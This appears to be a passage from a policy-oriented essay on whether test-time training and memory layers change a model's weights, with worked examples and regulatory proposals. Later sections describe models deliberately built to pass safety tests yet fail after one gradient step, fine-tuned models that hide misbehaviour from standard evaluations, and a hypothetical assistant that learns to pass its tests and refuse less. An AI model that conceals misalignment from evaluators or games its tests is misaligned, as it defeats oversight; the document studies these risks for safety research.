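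Even where the exact equivalence fails, the memory is still recurrent state. *ParaTTT* illustrates this with a faster way to run multi-layer memories. The algorithm starts by guessing all the gradients. Given that guess, the changes to the hidden layers follow a form of linear attention, and the last layer is a Gated DeltaNet. The algorithm uses their outputs to improve the guess, then repeats the process. While reading a prompt, it stops after a limited number of rounds, so the model may never compute the exact sequence of weights that the equations describe. Older recurrent networks also had non-linear updates, and their hidden states were still not weights.

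### The fixed-function argument

A more general argument does not depend on linear attention. The developer fixes the update rule and the starting values before release, so the text determines every later value of the memory. The output is a fixed function F(θ, x) of the base weights θ and the input x, where x includes any words the model has already written.

In the toy layer from the first section, one gradient step on the input (2, 1) raised the output for (1, 3) from 3.5 to 4. The following formula gives the same answer without changing any weight:

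3.5 + 0.1 × (3 − 2) × (2 × 1 + 1 × 3) = 4.

Here 3.5 is the original weights' output for (1, 3), 0.1 is the learning rate, 3 − 2 is the correction needed on (2, 1), and the last bracket measures how much the two inputs overlap. Testing the layer on pairs of inputs also tests the effect of the gradient step. The same is true of Kimi K3 if the tests include texts long enough for the memory to matter.

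But if being a fixed function of earlier inputs were enough to make a change an activation, no amount of training would ever change a model's weights. The weights produced by a full training run are also a fixed function of the starting weights, the training data and the random numbers used. Similarly, after six months, the hypothetical assistant CodeBot's answer is a fixed function of its original weights, every correction it has received and the current question.

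A theorem from 1991 makes the problem worse, because it implies that any weight change could in principle be redescribed as a change in activations. *Computing by Means of Physics-Based Optical Neural Networks* (2010) describes Cotter and Conwell's proof that any network that learns by changing its weights has an equivalent with fixed weights that learns the same things. This equivalent is recurrent and stores what it learns in signals that circulate through it. It is usually larger, because it has to contain the learning algorithm. The proof shows only that such a network exists, and for a large language model it might be impractically big.

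A defender could reply that the input should include only the current user's text, which a tester can supply, and not six months of other people's corrections. This separates Kimi K3 from CodeBot, but the distinction then depends on when the memory resets, not on whether it holds weights or activations.

### Other ways to separate the cases

A memory matrix in Kimi K3 is tiny compared with the whole model, and an ordinary attention head's cache soon outgrows it. A head with keys and values of the same length (128 numbers each) stores 256 numbers per token, so its cache is as large as the matrix after 64 tokens and keeps growing. A size limit strict enough to exclude memory layers would exclude ordinary transformers first. It could also miss fine-tuning done with a small adapter, which can change a model's behaviour considerably.

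A good reason to treat memory layers differently from fine-tuning by users is that the developer chooses the update rule. A user chooses the text that Kimi K3 reads, but Moonshot chose how the memory responds to it. In Sun and colleagues' layer, the formula for the learning rate keeps it below 1 for TTT-Linear and below 0.1 for TTT-MLP, whatever the text. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model chooses the data, the objective and the number of steps. But this reason doesn't distinguish memory layers from CodeBot, whose developer could also fix the update rule in advance and leave it running for years.

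The range of behaviour the changes can reach seems the most relevant to safety. A linear memory that starts at zero can return only combinations of the values it has stored, and fixed matrices produce all of those values. Changing the model's ordinary weights can alter how the model produces those values. Gozeten and colleagues prove that this kind of change can matter in their single layer of linear attention. To learn a rule with d unknown numbers from the prompt alone, the layer needs a number of examples proportional to d. With a gradient step on its own weights, it can succeed with far fewer examples in the prompt, as long as it can train on enough others. When those other examples are plentiful, the step works better from weights of zero than from the developer's pretrained weights.

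It is unclear how far this applies to large models, which have many layers and can already change their behaviour a great deal in response to a prompt. A rule based on a model's range of behaviour would also need a way to measure that range. If a regulator could measure it, it might as well apply the limit to every model, including those whose weights never change.

### Whether the view covers restored updates

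Part of the argument carries over to In-Place TTT and TTT-NTP, which change the last matrix of some of a transformer's MLPs. For the update it uses during training, TTT-NTP has an inner-product loss. Ouyang and colleagues derive from it a change of vzᵀ for each token, where z is the MLP's intermediate activation. For a later activation z, the changed layer therefore returns

Wz + η(v_1(z_1 · z) + … + v_t(z_t · z)),

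where η is the learning rate. The first term is the original layer and the second is linear attention over earlier tokens. A program could leave W untouched, calculate the second term separately, and get the same result. The ridge regression that TTT-NTP uses when answering has a different formula, but it also produces a change that the program could store beside W.

The argument from definitions is weaker for these designs because W is an ordinary parameter that the developer trained and released, whereas the changing matrix in a TTT layer is a hidden state from the start. If the program overwrites W, the model's weights have changed until the program restores them, even if another formula could give the same answer without overwriting W. An operator could avoid a rule against overwriting W by storing the change separately, so such a rule would affect how engineers write the software more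 than what the model can do.

The view is less useful for methods that take gradient steps through much of the model. Liu and colleagues limit their analysis to memories that associate keys with values, and they leave out end-to-end methods such as TTT-E2E. TTT-Discover, which uses reinforcement learning, is even less like linear attention. Under the fixed-function argument, even the adapter it trains would count as an activation, although developers use the same kind of training to produce the models they release.

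## The view that weights and activations differ only in degree

The equivalence between memory layers and attention also supports the opposite conclusion. If taking gradient steps on a small matrix amounts to looking things up in a cache, then perhaps looking things up in a cache is a way of changing weights. Every prompt would then change a model's weights slightly, and a ban on weight changes would either cover every language model or depend on a distinction that does not exist.

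*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) explicitly defends the technical part of this view, stating that there is no clear border between training and use. The conclusion about bans is a reconstruction, because the research behind it is about how models learn, not how to regulate them.

### A prompt as a change to one matrix

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, analyse a transformer block, which is an attention layer followed by an MLP. Take one token of a prompt, which they call the query token, and treat the text before it as its context. Without the context, the attention layer would output some list of numbers, a, for this token. With the context, it outputs a different list, a′. The MLP begins by multiplying what it receives by a matrix W, so with the context it computes Wa′. Dherin and colleagues look for a changed matrix that would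 give the same result without the context:

(W + ΔW)a = Wa′.

Their solution is

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²,

where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. This is a rank-one matrix, like the change from a single gradient step in Gozeten and colleagues' model.

Suppose W is the identity matrix, a is (1, 0) and a′ is (1, 1). The difference a′ − a is (0, 1), W leaves it unchanged, and ‖a‖² is 1. Multiplying each entry of (0, 1) by each entry of (1, 0) gives

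ΔW = [[0, 0], [1, 0]].

The changed matrix, [[1, 0], [1, 1]], turns (1, 0) into (1, 1), which is what the original matrix returns when the context is present. The rest of the block receives the same numbers either way, so its output is the same.

The second column of ΔW could contain any numbers and the change would still work, because the second entry of a is zero. The formula gives the smallest change that works, measured by the sum of its squared entries. This change also keeps the matrix's output the same for any list at right angles to a, so (0, 1) still gives (0, 1).

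The theorem requires only that the list a is not all zeros, that the first layer can run with or without the context, and that the next step is multiplication by a matrix. The first layer could be recurrent, for example, instead of attention. The equivalence also requires a change to one of the MLP's biases in real transformers, which add each layer's input to its output. By Innocenti and Achour's account, the original result covered only the last token and the first block. Their 2025 paper, *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extends it to every token and every block, and includes layer normalisation, a rescaling step in real transformers.

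Dherin and colleagues checked the equivalence in a 10-layer transformer. Its outputs with the prompt and with the changed weights differed by only about 0.000001. Both teams used models that predict numbers from a linear rule, not language models. This matters little for the equivalence, since the algebra is the same whatever the model was trained on.

### What the theorem leaves out

The implied change is different for every query token. Suppose a second token has a = (0, 1) without the context and a′ = (1, 1) with it. The formula then gives the change [[0, 1], [0, 0]]. The first token's change doesn't work for the second token, because the matrix it produces, [[1, 0], [1, 1]], turns (0, 1) into (0, 1) instead of (1, 1). In a model with 32 blocks, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would imply about 32,000 different changes, each valid for one token in one block.

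None of these changes takes place in the computer. Dherin and colleagues describe the changed-weight calculation as one "that is never performed on the hardware". TTT-NTP, by contrast, overwrites its selected matrices and uses the new values for the whole answer. An inspector who read the computer's memory during the answer would find different numbers in those matrices, but would find the original W in an ordinary transformer.

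The equivalence alone also can't show that prompting is a form of training, because any change in a layer's input has an equivalent change in the layer's weights. Suppose a spreadsheet multiplies a quantity by a price of £2. Raising the quantity from 5 to 6 raises the result from £10 to £12, as would keeping the quantity at 5 and raising the price to £2.40. Dherin and colleagues' formula gives this £0.40 increase, but the price in the spreadsheet is still £2.

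Dherin and colleagues offer some evidence beyond the algebra. They gave a transformer examples of a linear rule in its prompt, and separately fine-tuned its MLP weights on the same examples. The error fell similarly in both cases, and the weight changes implied by the prompt pointed in much the same direction as those made by fine-tuning. They also note that other researchers have edited facts in language models with explicit rank-one weight changes, so a change of this form can have a lasting effect if someone saves it in the model file.

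They then turned a prompt into an actual weight change. For one context, they calculated the implied changes for up to 100 sample queries and fitted a single matrix, which they call a "thought patch", as closely as possible to all of them. In the two-token example, the patch [[0, 1], [1, 0]] would work exactly for both tokens. It would fail for a third token whose output should go from (1, 1) to (1, 2), because the changed matrix returns (2, 2). Patches fitted to more sample queries worked better on 100 new ones. The test used a single-layer transformer and linear rules, so it is unclear whether a patch could replace a long prompt in a large language model. If it could, an operator could convert a conversation into a weight change and save it, and a rule that covered only one of these two forms would be easy to avoid.

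### Whether prompts cause gradient descent

An earlier and bolder claim is that a transformer learns from examples in its prompt by carrying out gradient descent. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) shows how to choose key, query and value matrices so that a single layer of linear attention has exactly the same effect as one gradient step on the examples.

Suppose the prompt contains two examples of the rule y = 2x, namely (1, 2) and (2, 4), and then asks for the answer at x = 3. A learner that predicts y = wx, starts at w = 0 and uses half the squared error has a gradient of −2 × 1 − 4 × 2 = −10. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step takes w to 1, and the prediction for x = 3 is 3. The attention layer can use the x values as keys, the y values as values and 3 as the query. It then computes

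0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 3.

The layer also subtracts the new prediction from each example's answer, leaving remainders of 1 and 2. A second layer of the same kind can use these remainders to take a second step, to w = 1.5, which predicts 4.5. Further layers would come closer to the correct answer, 6. No weight in the network changes, but the activations behave as if the learner's w existed.

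This shows that a transformer could work this way, but not that real ones do. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that transformers can carry out many algorithms if their weights have the right values, but that whether training finds those values is a separate question. The supporting experiments trained transformers on random linear-regression problems. Gozeten and colleagues cite theoretical work showing similarly that the best possible one-layer linear model takes one step of a form of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt.

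Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that these models were trained specifically to learn from examples, whereas language models acquire the ability as a by-product of predicting text. They compared prompting with actual gradient descent in the language model LLaMA-7B. The two differed in how sensitive they were to the order of the examples and in how they changed the probabilities of possible answers. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis". LLaMA-7B is small and old by current standards, so newer models may behave differently, but evidence from a language model is more relevant to a rule about language models.

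Even in a simple linear model, prompting and a gradient step can have effects of different sizes. In Gozeten and colleagues' model with 100 unknowns and 100 examples in the prompt, one gradient step on 100 extra examples lowered the error from 0.5 to about 0.44. If the prompt instead contained all 200 examples, and the developer had trained the model for prompts of that length, the error would be about 100/(200 + 100) = 0.33. In this case, adding examples to the prompt, which a ban on weight changes would allow, reduces the error more than the gradient step, which the ban would prohibit.

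### Parts of a model ordered by how often they change

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz and colleagues, who include all three designers of Titans, describe a model as a set of parts that each store information from their own stream of data. The parts differ in their update frequency, the number of times each one changes per unit of time. A part that changes more often is "faster". If two parts change equally often but one needs the other's result first, the part that supplies the result counts as faster. The argument doesn't depend on real transformers carrying out gradient descent on their prompts.

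An ordinary transformer has only the two extremes. Behrouz and colleagues assign attention an infinite frequency, because it keeps no compressed memory to adjust and works out its answer afresh from all the stored keys and values. The MLP weights have a frequency of zero once pre-training ends. The systems described earlier fill in much of the space between:

| Part | How often it changes in use |
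|---|---|
| Attention | Infinite frequency, by definition |
| Memory matrix in Kimi K3 | Every token |
| TTT layer with batches | Every 16 tokens |
| Changing MLPs in TTT-E2E | About every 1,000 tokens |
| Changing matrices in TTT-NTP | Once per prompt |
| Weights of CodeBot (hypothetical) | Whenever users accept, reject or correct a suggestion |
| MLP weights in an ordinary transformer | Never |

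Behrouz and colleagues extend the scale to training. They describe pre-training as in-context learning in which the context is the entire training set. They also count a recurrent network's hidden state among its parameters, although developers do not usually call it a parameter. If a court adopted this usage, Kimi K3's memory matrices would be parameters, and a draft like MIRI's would cover them without any argument about what the drafters intended.

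But Behrouz and colleagues also make points that support the opposing view. They classify test-time training as a form of in-context learning, because what the model has learned disappears when the context does. They attribute the familiar division between training and use to the fact that nothing passes from the fast parts of today's models to the slow ones. Whether this transfer happens is a fact about how a system works, so a rule could refer to it even if the parts differ only in speed.

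#### HOPE

Behrouz and colleagues designed the HOPE architecture to cover more of this scale. One half, the continuum memory system, replaces a transformer's single MLP with a chain of MLPs that update at different intervals. Each MLP adds up its gradients over a fixed number of tokens, then applies them in a single update. With intervals of 16, 256, 4,096 and 65,536 tokens, the four MLPs would update 6,250, 390, 24 and 1 times over a text of 100,000 tokens. MLPs that update more often adapt faster but forget sooner.

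In one version, a slower MLP learns the starting values for the next faster one, which resets to those values at the end of its own stretch of text. A "temporary" change within one model may therefore last for a paragraph, a chapter or a whole book.

A developer can also build this system from an existing model. Behrouz and colleagues started from the MLPs of two Llama 3 models and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. On three tasks of sorting short texts into 70 to 150 categories, the resulting models were more accurate than the other methods they compared, including in-context learning in Llama models with the same extra training. They note that as the internal learning rate approaches zero, the MLPs stay close to their original values. An operator could therefore raise that rate gradually, turning an almost frozen model into one that changes its own weights substantially, and no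 particular setting would mark where it started to "train".

### Networks that modify themselves

The other half of HOPE is a memory that its designers call "self-modifying". The parts that produce the keys, values, learning rate and forgetting gate are fixed in Titans, but in HOPE they are also memories and change as the model processes its input, alongside the main memory that stores the content. Only the matrix that produces queries stays fixed. Each memory also generates its own targets, so what it has already stored affects what it learns next.

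This weakens one reason for treating memory layers differently from fine-tuning, namely that the developer chooses the update rule. HOPE's developer chooses the general form of the rule and all the starting values, but after a thousand tokens the learning rate depends on memories that the user's text has changed. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts this half of HOPE to images, reports that unconstrained updates cause a stability problem and adds a control on the step size.

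The idea goes back to the early 1990s. In *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, Schmidhuber described a network in which every connection has an address. The network uses some of its outputs to select a connection, and can then read and change that connection's weight. It can also change the weights that control this selection, so it can in principle change how it changes itself. He defined the network's current algorithm as its current weights "plus the current activations", treating both as parts of one algorithm. He called the design a thought experiment and warned that it needed a lot of computation and would be hard to train.

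Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, made the idea practical with the delta rule. A single matrix W does everything in the layer:

1. It turns the input into an output, a key, a query and a learning rate.
2. The layer looks up what W currently returns for the key and for the query.
3. It changes W so that the key returns something closer to what the query returned.

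Training by gradient descent sets only the starting values of W. The same matrix is a trained parameter before the first token and a changing state from then on, whereas DeltaNet has one set of numbers that stays fixed and another that changes.

The benefits were modest in practice. On a test of recognising new kinds of objects from five examples each, the self-modifying model scored 61.4 per cent and DeltaNet scored 62.7. When the images switched partway through from handwritten characters to photographs of objects, the self-modifying model scored 53.3 per cent on the photographs and DeltaNet scored 50.4. Irie and colleagues describe such networks as capable, in principle, of "recursive self-improvement", which is also what worries supporters of a ban. A statute that used the phrase without defining it might therefore cover a small image classifier.

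### Trained caches and learned prefixes

Some numbers have the form of activations but come from training. To make a learned prefix, a developer freezes the base weights, places a few invented tokens in front of every prompt, and uses gradient descent to set the keys and values that these tokens contribute to the KV cache. An operator could similarly train a compact KV cache on a longer text, such as a manual, until the model answers questions about it as if the full text were in its prompt.

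Gradient descent can train a cache entry in the same way as a weight. Suppose a linear-attention cache holds one entry with the key (1, 0) and the value 0, and the correct output for the query (1, 0) is 1. The error is −1, and a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.5 raises the stored value to 0.5. A trained prefix can also be large. In a model with 32 attention layers, each storing eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers per token, a prefix of 100 tokens would contain about 6.6 million trained numbers, and training them would not change the hash of the base file.

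These numbers seem to fit SB 53's definition of a weight, because training adjusts them and they help determine the output. A cache computed from a typed instruction has the same format, and the model uses it in the same way, but it doesn't fit the definition because no training adjusted it. MIRI's draft probably counts training a prefix as a training run, though its exemption for methods such as prompting might exempt it. To classify a stored cache, an inspector would need records of how the operator made it.

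This is better evidence for a difference of degree than Dherin and colleagues' theorem, because the numbers are actually stored in memory and an operator can reuse them for any number of users. It shows that "weight" and "activation" can describe either how a number came about or what the model does with it. In ordinary models, each origin corresponds to one use, so one word covers both.

### Drawing a line across a continuum

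A rule can be useful even when it doesn't follow a sharp natural boundary. Speed limits and the legal age of adulthood set thresholds where nothing changes abruptly in the driver or the person. AI rules already do the same. SB 53 covers a model trained with 1.01 × 10^26 operations but not one trained with 9.9 × 10^25, although the two would be hard to tell apart. Such a threshold needs to be measurable and hard to avoid, and it should roughly follow the danger the rule is meant to address.

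Update frequency is easy to measure but does badly on the other two requirements. A ban on frequent changes would cover Kimi K3's memory, but CodeBot's operator could avoid it by saving up users' corrections and applying them once a night. A rule could instead exempt anything that changes at least once every 2,000 tokens, on the theory that fast-changing memories soon lose what they store. This would exempt Kimi K3 and TTT-E2E, but not TTT-NTP when it reads prompts longer than that, even though it restores its weights after every answer. CodeBot's operator could also qualify by splitting its updates into thousands of tiny ones and applying them continuously.

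A limit on the size of the change would not separate prompts from real weight changes, whether it measured rank or magnitude. The change implied by a prompt, a real gradient step and an edit to a stored fact can all have rank one. In the first worked example, the change implied by the prompt is about 71 per cent as large as W, measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries, while a much smaller real change might remove a safety rule. A limit on the share of released weights that an operator may overwrite would be easier to enforce. But a 5 per cent limit, for example, would cover the 760-million-parameter version of TTT-E2E, which changes about 12 per cent of its weights for one text, and miss TTT-Discover, whose adapter overwrites none.

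A more promising measure is how much later output a single change can affect. The change in Dherin and colleagues' theorem applies to one token in one block. A change to Kimi K3's memory can affect the rest of one text, and a change to CodeBot's weights can affect every later user. Some cases fall in between, such as an AI agent that works on one task for weeks. But there is a large difference between affecting one user's session and affecting everyone's, and an operator's records could show which of these a system's changes can do.

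## The view that any update after testing makes a different model

Suppose an institute tests the toy layer from the first section and reports that it gives 3.5 for the input (1, 3). When a user later submits the same input, the layer has just taken its gradient step and gives 4. The institute's report is accurate about the layer it tested, but nobody tested the layer that produced the user's result. That is still true if the operator restores the old weights a second later.

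On the precautionary view, a test justifies trust only in the exact system tested. Once the parameters change, even briefly, the system is untested until someone tests it again. A brief change can also do lasting harm. If a model explains how to build a weapon while its weights are altered, the user still has the explanation after the base weights are restored. Researchers have argued for this view in the case of updates that are kept, and extending it to temporary updates is a reconstruction.

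Regulators of medical software have faced the same problem. *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration, notes that the AI devices the agency had allowed onto the market typically used "locked" algorithms, which do not change with use and always give the same result for the same input. An adaptive algorithm may later give a different output for the same input than it did when the agency cleared it.

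### How an evaluation expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes the argument in the most detail, using CodeBot as its example. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware and gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities. It then learns from its users for six months. Security researchers discuss attacks with it for legitimate reasons, and it learns more about attacking software. Other users push back when it refuses, and most of them turn out to have good reasons, so over thousands of conversations it learns to refuse less often. The model described in the evaluators' report no longer exists, even though nobody has attacked CodeBot.

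Some experimental evidence supports this view. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) measured the safety of several models before and after they trained on data they had generated. Safety declined in all of them, and the losses accumulated as self-training continued.

Repeating the tests is difficult. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a model that learns from every interaction would also learn from the tests, and might learn to pass them instead of becoming safer. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, adds that testers could hardly recreate months of accumulated memory before a release, and that regularly auditing the model afterwards would take a lot of resources.

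Much of this applies only to updates that are kept. CodeBot's refusals wear away over thousands of conversations, but a model that resets after each text can change only within one conversation. Testers can also question such a model as often as they like without lasting effect, as long as the operator undoes the changes after each test.

Temporary updates also fall on the safer side of the Initiative's distinction between looking up text and changing weights. An operator can delete a harmful document that a model retrieves, but if the model has absorbed a harmful pattern into its weights, nobody knows how to reliably find that pattern among everything else the weights do and remove it. A temporary update is as easy to remove as a document, because the operator can clear the memory or reload the base weights.

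Part of the argument still applies when the original weights are later restored. The Initiative notes that the weights that make a model safe are not separate from those that make it capable, so an update to a transformer's MLPs could weaken its refusals for the length of one text. According to the LessWrong post, the risks are much more severe when updates are "unbounded", meaning that the model can drift arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators tested. Restoring the weights limits how long the drift lasts, but not how far it goes in the meantime. TTT-Discover, for example, trains on about 410 million tokens before the operator removes its adapter.

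### Two models that differ only after an update

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, examines how much testing a model before an update can show about its behaviour after the update. The paper starts with a list of forbidden pairs, each a question and an answer that the model must not give. A model is aligned if it gives none of the forbidden answers. It is robustly aligned, for a particular set of update data, if it still gives none of them after a single gradient step on that data, whatever the size of the step. The tester may ask any number of questions but sees only the answers.

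Two very small models illustrate the main idea. Model P multiplies its input by 1 and then by 1 again. Model Q multiplies its input by 10 and then by 0.1. Both return every input unchanged, so testing their outputs can't distinguish them. Now each takes one gradient step towards returning 2 for the input 1, with a learning rate of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss. The gradient for each weight is the error times the input times the other weight. Both of P's weights rise from 1 to 1.1, and it now returns 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. Q's first weight rises only from 10 to 10.01, but its second rises from 0.1 to 1.1, and it now returns 10.01 × 1.1 ≈ 11.01. Replacing Q's starting weights with another number and its reciprocal could give any result from 1.21 upwards.

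In the proof, Bakman and colleagues split a network's last layer into two and multiply one part by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse, which leaves every answer unchanged. They show that some choice of matrix makes the updated network give a chosen forbidden answer to a chosen question. The split layer must have at least two hidden units, and the network must make some error on the update data, since otherwise the gradient is zero. The update data, weighted by those errors, must also not be at right angles to the forbidden question. In a second theorem, they show that the number of forbidden answers a network can hide this way can grow in proportion to its number of hidden parameters.

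Therefore, no list of questions, however long, can certify that a model will stay aligned after an update. But the theorem shows only that such models can exist, not that ordinary training produces them. It also applies only to testers who see only the answers given before the update. Anyone who could read the weights of P and Q, or who applied the gradient step and then asked a question, would notice the difference at once.

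Bakman and colleagues then built fragile models on purpose. They trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to behave well as they were and badly after one gradient step on 32 harmless, general-purpose instructions. These are the results for Llama, in per cent:

| Measure | Ordinary model, before | Ordinary model, after | Fragile model, before | Fragile model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful requests (AdvBench) | 97.5 | 97.3 | 95.4 | 8.5 |
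| Correct answers to trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 58.8 | 58.2 | 54.9 | 6.2 |
| Score for revealing private information (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The fragile model would have passed a standard safety test, but one harmless step then made it fail almost completely. The ordinary Llama hardly changed. The ordinary Mistral was a little less stable. Its score on the harmful requests fell from 85.2 to 78.6 per cent after a step on mathematics problems, and it broke down altogether at the largest step size. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that the extreme fragility arises without deliberate training, though they think milder forms may.

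The effect also depended on the update data. The fragile Llama gave safe responses to only 9.4 per cent of the harmful requests when the step used different instructions from the same collection, and to 92.3 per cent when it used mathematics problems. A tester who checked the model after an update on mathematics would have passed it, but a user whose text resembled the original instructions would have set off the failure. Testing a model after sample updates is better than testing it only before them, but the samples need to resemble what users will supply.

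The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has proposed a "drift bound" that would keep a deployed model within a measurable distance of its tested state and require a new evaluation if it went further. If regulators measured the distance between weights, a small distance would not guarantee a small change in behaviour, because the effect of a given change depends on how the network is built. Measuring behaviour would be more reliable, but someone would have to test the model after its updates, which is the work the bound was meant to avoid.

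Bakman and colleagues name test-time training among the updates that concern them. *Test-Time Training Undermines Existing Safety Guardrails* (2026) reports that brief test-time updates can weaken a model's safeguards.

### What a test of a memory layer already covers

Kimi K3 cannot answer a test question without updating its memory, so a test of the model also tests the updates. The theorem in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* requires that testers can question the model before any update, which is impossible with a memory layer. If two versions of Kimi K3 gave the same answers to every possible text, they would also give the same answers after every memory update, because the texts cause the updates.

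Under a literal reading of the precautionary view, Kimi K3 would be untested from its first token, and retesting would not help because the next token would change the memory again. The FDA's definition is more useful. Under it, Kimi K3 is locked, apart from the random choice of words, as long as its memory resets for each new text, but CodeBot is not locked.

An institute can test only a small fraction of all texts, and very long ones are the most likely gap. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, studied Mamba, RWKV and gated linear attention, which also compress earlier text into a memory of fixed size. These models sometimes did much worse on texts longer than those in their training. In a small Mamba-2 model trained on 2,048 tokens at a time, the numbers in the memory were spread almost twice as widely after 8,192 tokens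 as after 2,048. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu attribute the worse performance to the memory reaching states that never occurred in training, which the rest of the network has not learned to use.

The experiments measured how well the models predicted text, not how safely they behaved, and did not include delta-rule layers or Titans. The problem could also be fixed with about 500 extra training steps, roughly 0.1 per cent of the original training, which let models trained on 2,000 tokens handle 128,000. One remedy was to start each training text with the memory left over from a different text.

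Even so, the finding is a reason not to rely on short questions. AdvBench consists of 500 short harmful instructions, so a test like it would examine Kimi K3's memory only near its starting values, although the model can read far longer texts. Testers could adapt Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's remedy and ask the same questions after the model has read a long document or worked through a long task.

### Comparing an updated model with a frozen one

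Frozen models also change their behaviour after testing. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports tests that asked models the same questions before and after a long discussion or reading task, with no change to their weights. After GPT-5 had debated moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model for ten rounds, its stated beliefs had shifted by 54.7 per cent and the actions it chose by 40.6 per cent. Grok 4's stated views on political issues shifted by 27.2 per cent after it read texts from the opposing side. The effect depended on the task, and GPT-5's stated views shifted by only 1.7 per cent when it did its own research on the web.

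A test can also miss bad behaviour in a frozen model. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined versions of GPT-4.1 that developers had fine-tuned on insecure computer code, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Adding a special instruction during the fine-tuning made the models look much better on standard tests. Without any further update, they still misbehaved when a later prompt recalled the insecure code, for example by mentioning that the model writes such code. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

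If a change of this kind makes a different model, the precautionary view covers every chatbot, and its supporters lose their reason for singling out weights. If it does not, they need to show that an update adds risk beyond that of reading the same material. Testing this requires comparing the updated model with a frozen model that has the material in its prompt. Suppose a model refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests in a test, but only 80 after a temporary update on some document. If the frozen model refuses 82 with the document in its prompt, reading accounts for 16 of the 18 lost refusals and the update for two. If the frozen model refuses 97, the update accounts for 17 of the 18.

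Few experiments make this comparison for safety. The full version of *Test-Time Training Undermines Existing Safety Guardrails* does so in at least one setting. Bakman and colleagues' main experiments do not include a frozen model with the 32 instructions in its prompt. *Your Agent May Misevolve* compares models before and after self-training, which does not separate the effect of the weight changes from that of the material. Geng and colleagues tested only the frozen half of the comparison. The comparison is more common in research on capabilities. Feng and colleagues, for instance, measured how well models used the same long texts with and without In-Place TTT's updates.

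The theorem in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* partly fills this gap. It concerns two models that give the same answer to every input, so adding the update data to the prompt would not reveal any difference. But after one gradient step on that data, one model stays safe and the other gives a forbidden answer. Training a model on material can therefore be dangerous even when putting the same material in its prompt is not, though it is unclear how often this happens in models that nobody has sabotaged.

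The precautionary argument is weakest for memory layers that the institute has tested on long and varied texts, because those tests include the updates. It is strongest for restored updates on data that the tester never saw. Suppose an operator adds TTT-NTP to a language model after an institute has tested it. The institute examined only the base weights, but each user's prompt now produces weights that nobody has examined, in layers the model also relies on for its refusals. Repeating the tests with the updates switched on would help if the test prompts resembled real users' prompts. For TTT-Discover, which costs about $500 per run, testing the model after training on 500 different problems would cost about $250,000, and a user could still bring a problem unlike any of them.

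## The view that what matters is whether the update is kept

A rule could instead allow every update that the operator discards at the end of a sequence, and treat a change as a modification of the model only if it carries over to later, separate inputs. Kimi K3 would comply if its memory returned to its starting values for each new text, and TTT-E2E would comply if the operator reloaded the base weights. CodeBot, the hypothetical assistant that learns from its users for months, would break the rule.

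The main argument for this rule is that kept updates accumulate and reach other people. If every sequence starts from the base weights, every user starts with the model that the institute tested. Supporters of the rule would still have to accept the risk of harm within a sequence or reduce it with longer and more varied tests.

As a legal rule, this view is reconstructed from research on continual learning, which is learning that continues after a system's release. Researchers in the field often define it by whether changes last, but they wrote those definitions to improve testing, not to decide which updates a law should allow.

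### Three levels of continual learning

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, divide a system's use into turns and sessions. A session consists of the turns that share one context window, the text that a model can take into account at once. They then distinguish three levels of continual learning:

- *In-context* learning builds up over the turns of one session and does not last beyond it. An ordinary chatbot that follows a conversation does this.
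- *Storage-based* learning writes information to an external store, which the system can consult in later sessions. The weights stay fixed. Examples include a chatbot's memory feature and the files that an AI agent writes for itself.
- *Parameter-based* learning changes the system's parameters after release, in response to experience, and the changes persist across turns and sessions.

They call a system with none of these "frozen". They leave out one-off changes, such as fine-tuning that a user starts or a new version from the developer, because their subject is continuous, automatic learning.

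Their notation gives a compact way to write the persistence test. Let z_(s,t) be the system's state after turn t of session s, including its weights, its memories and the text so far. The output depends on this state and on the new input. In a frozen system, the state always equals its value at release, z_(0,0). The persistence test is weaker and requires only that

z_(s,0) = z_(0,0) for every session s.

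The state may change by any amount during a session, but each session must begin from the released state. Of the three levels, only in-context learning meets this rule. Read strictly, the rule therefore covers notes in a file as well as weights. A narrower version would cover only the numerical part of the state, such as weights and fast weights.

Test-time training does not fit neatly into the three levels. On their project page, Pacchiardi and colleagues give it as an example of parameter-based learning and cite a 2022 method for images. Their definition of that level requires changes to persist across sessions, but many versions of test-time training reset the weights, including the standard 2019 method and TTT-E2E. Pacchiardi and colleagues also place *Nested Learning* at that level, although Behrouz and colleagues classify test-time training as in-context learning.

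The difficulty is that the levels depend both on what changes and on how long the change lasts. Separating the two leaves one combination without a level:

| What changes | Ends with the session | Carries over to later sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Text or cached activations | In-context | Storage-based |
| Weights or fast weights | No level (Kimi K3's memory, TTT-E2E) | Parameter-based (CodeBot) |

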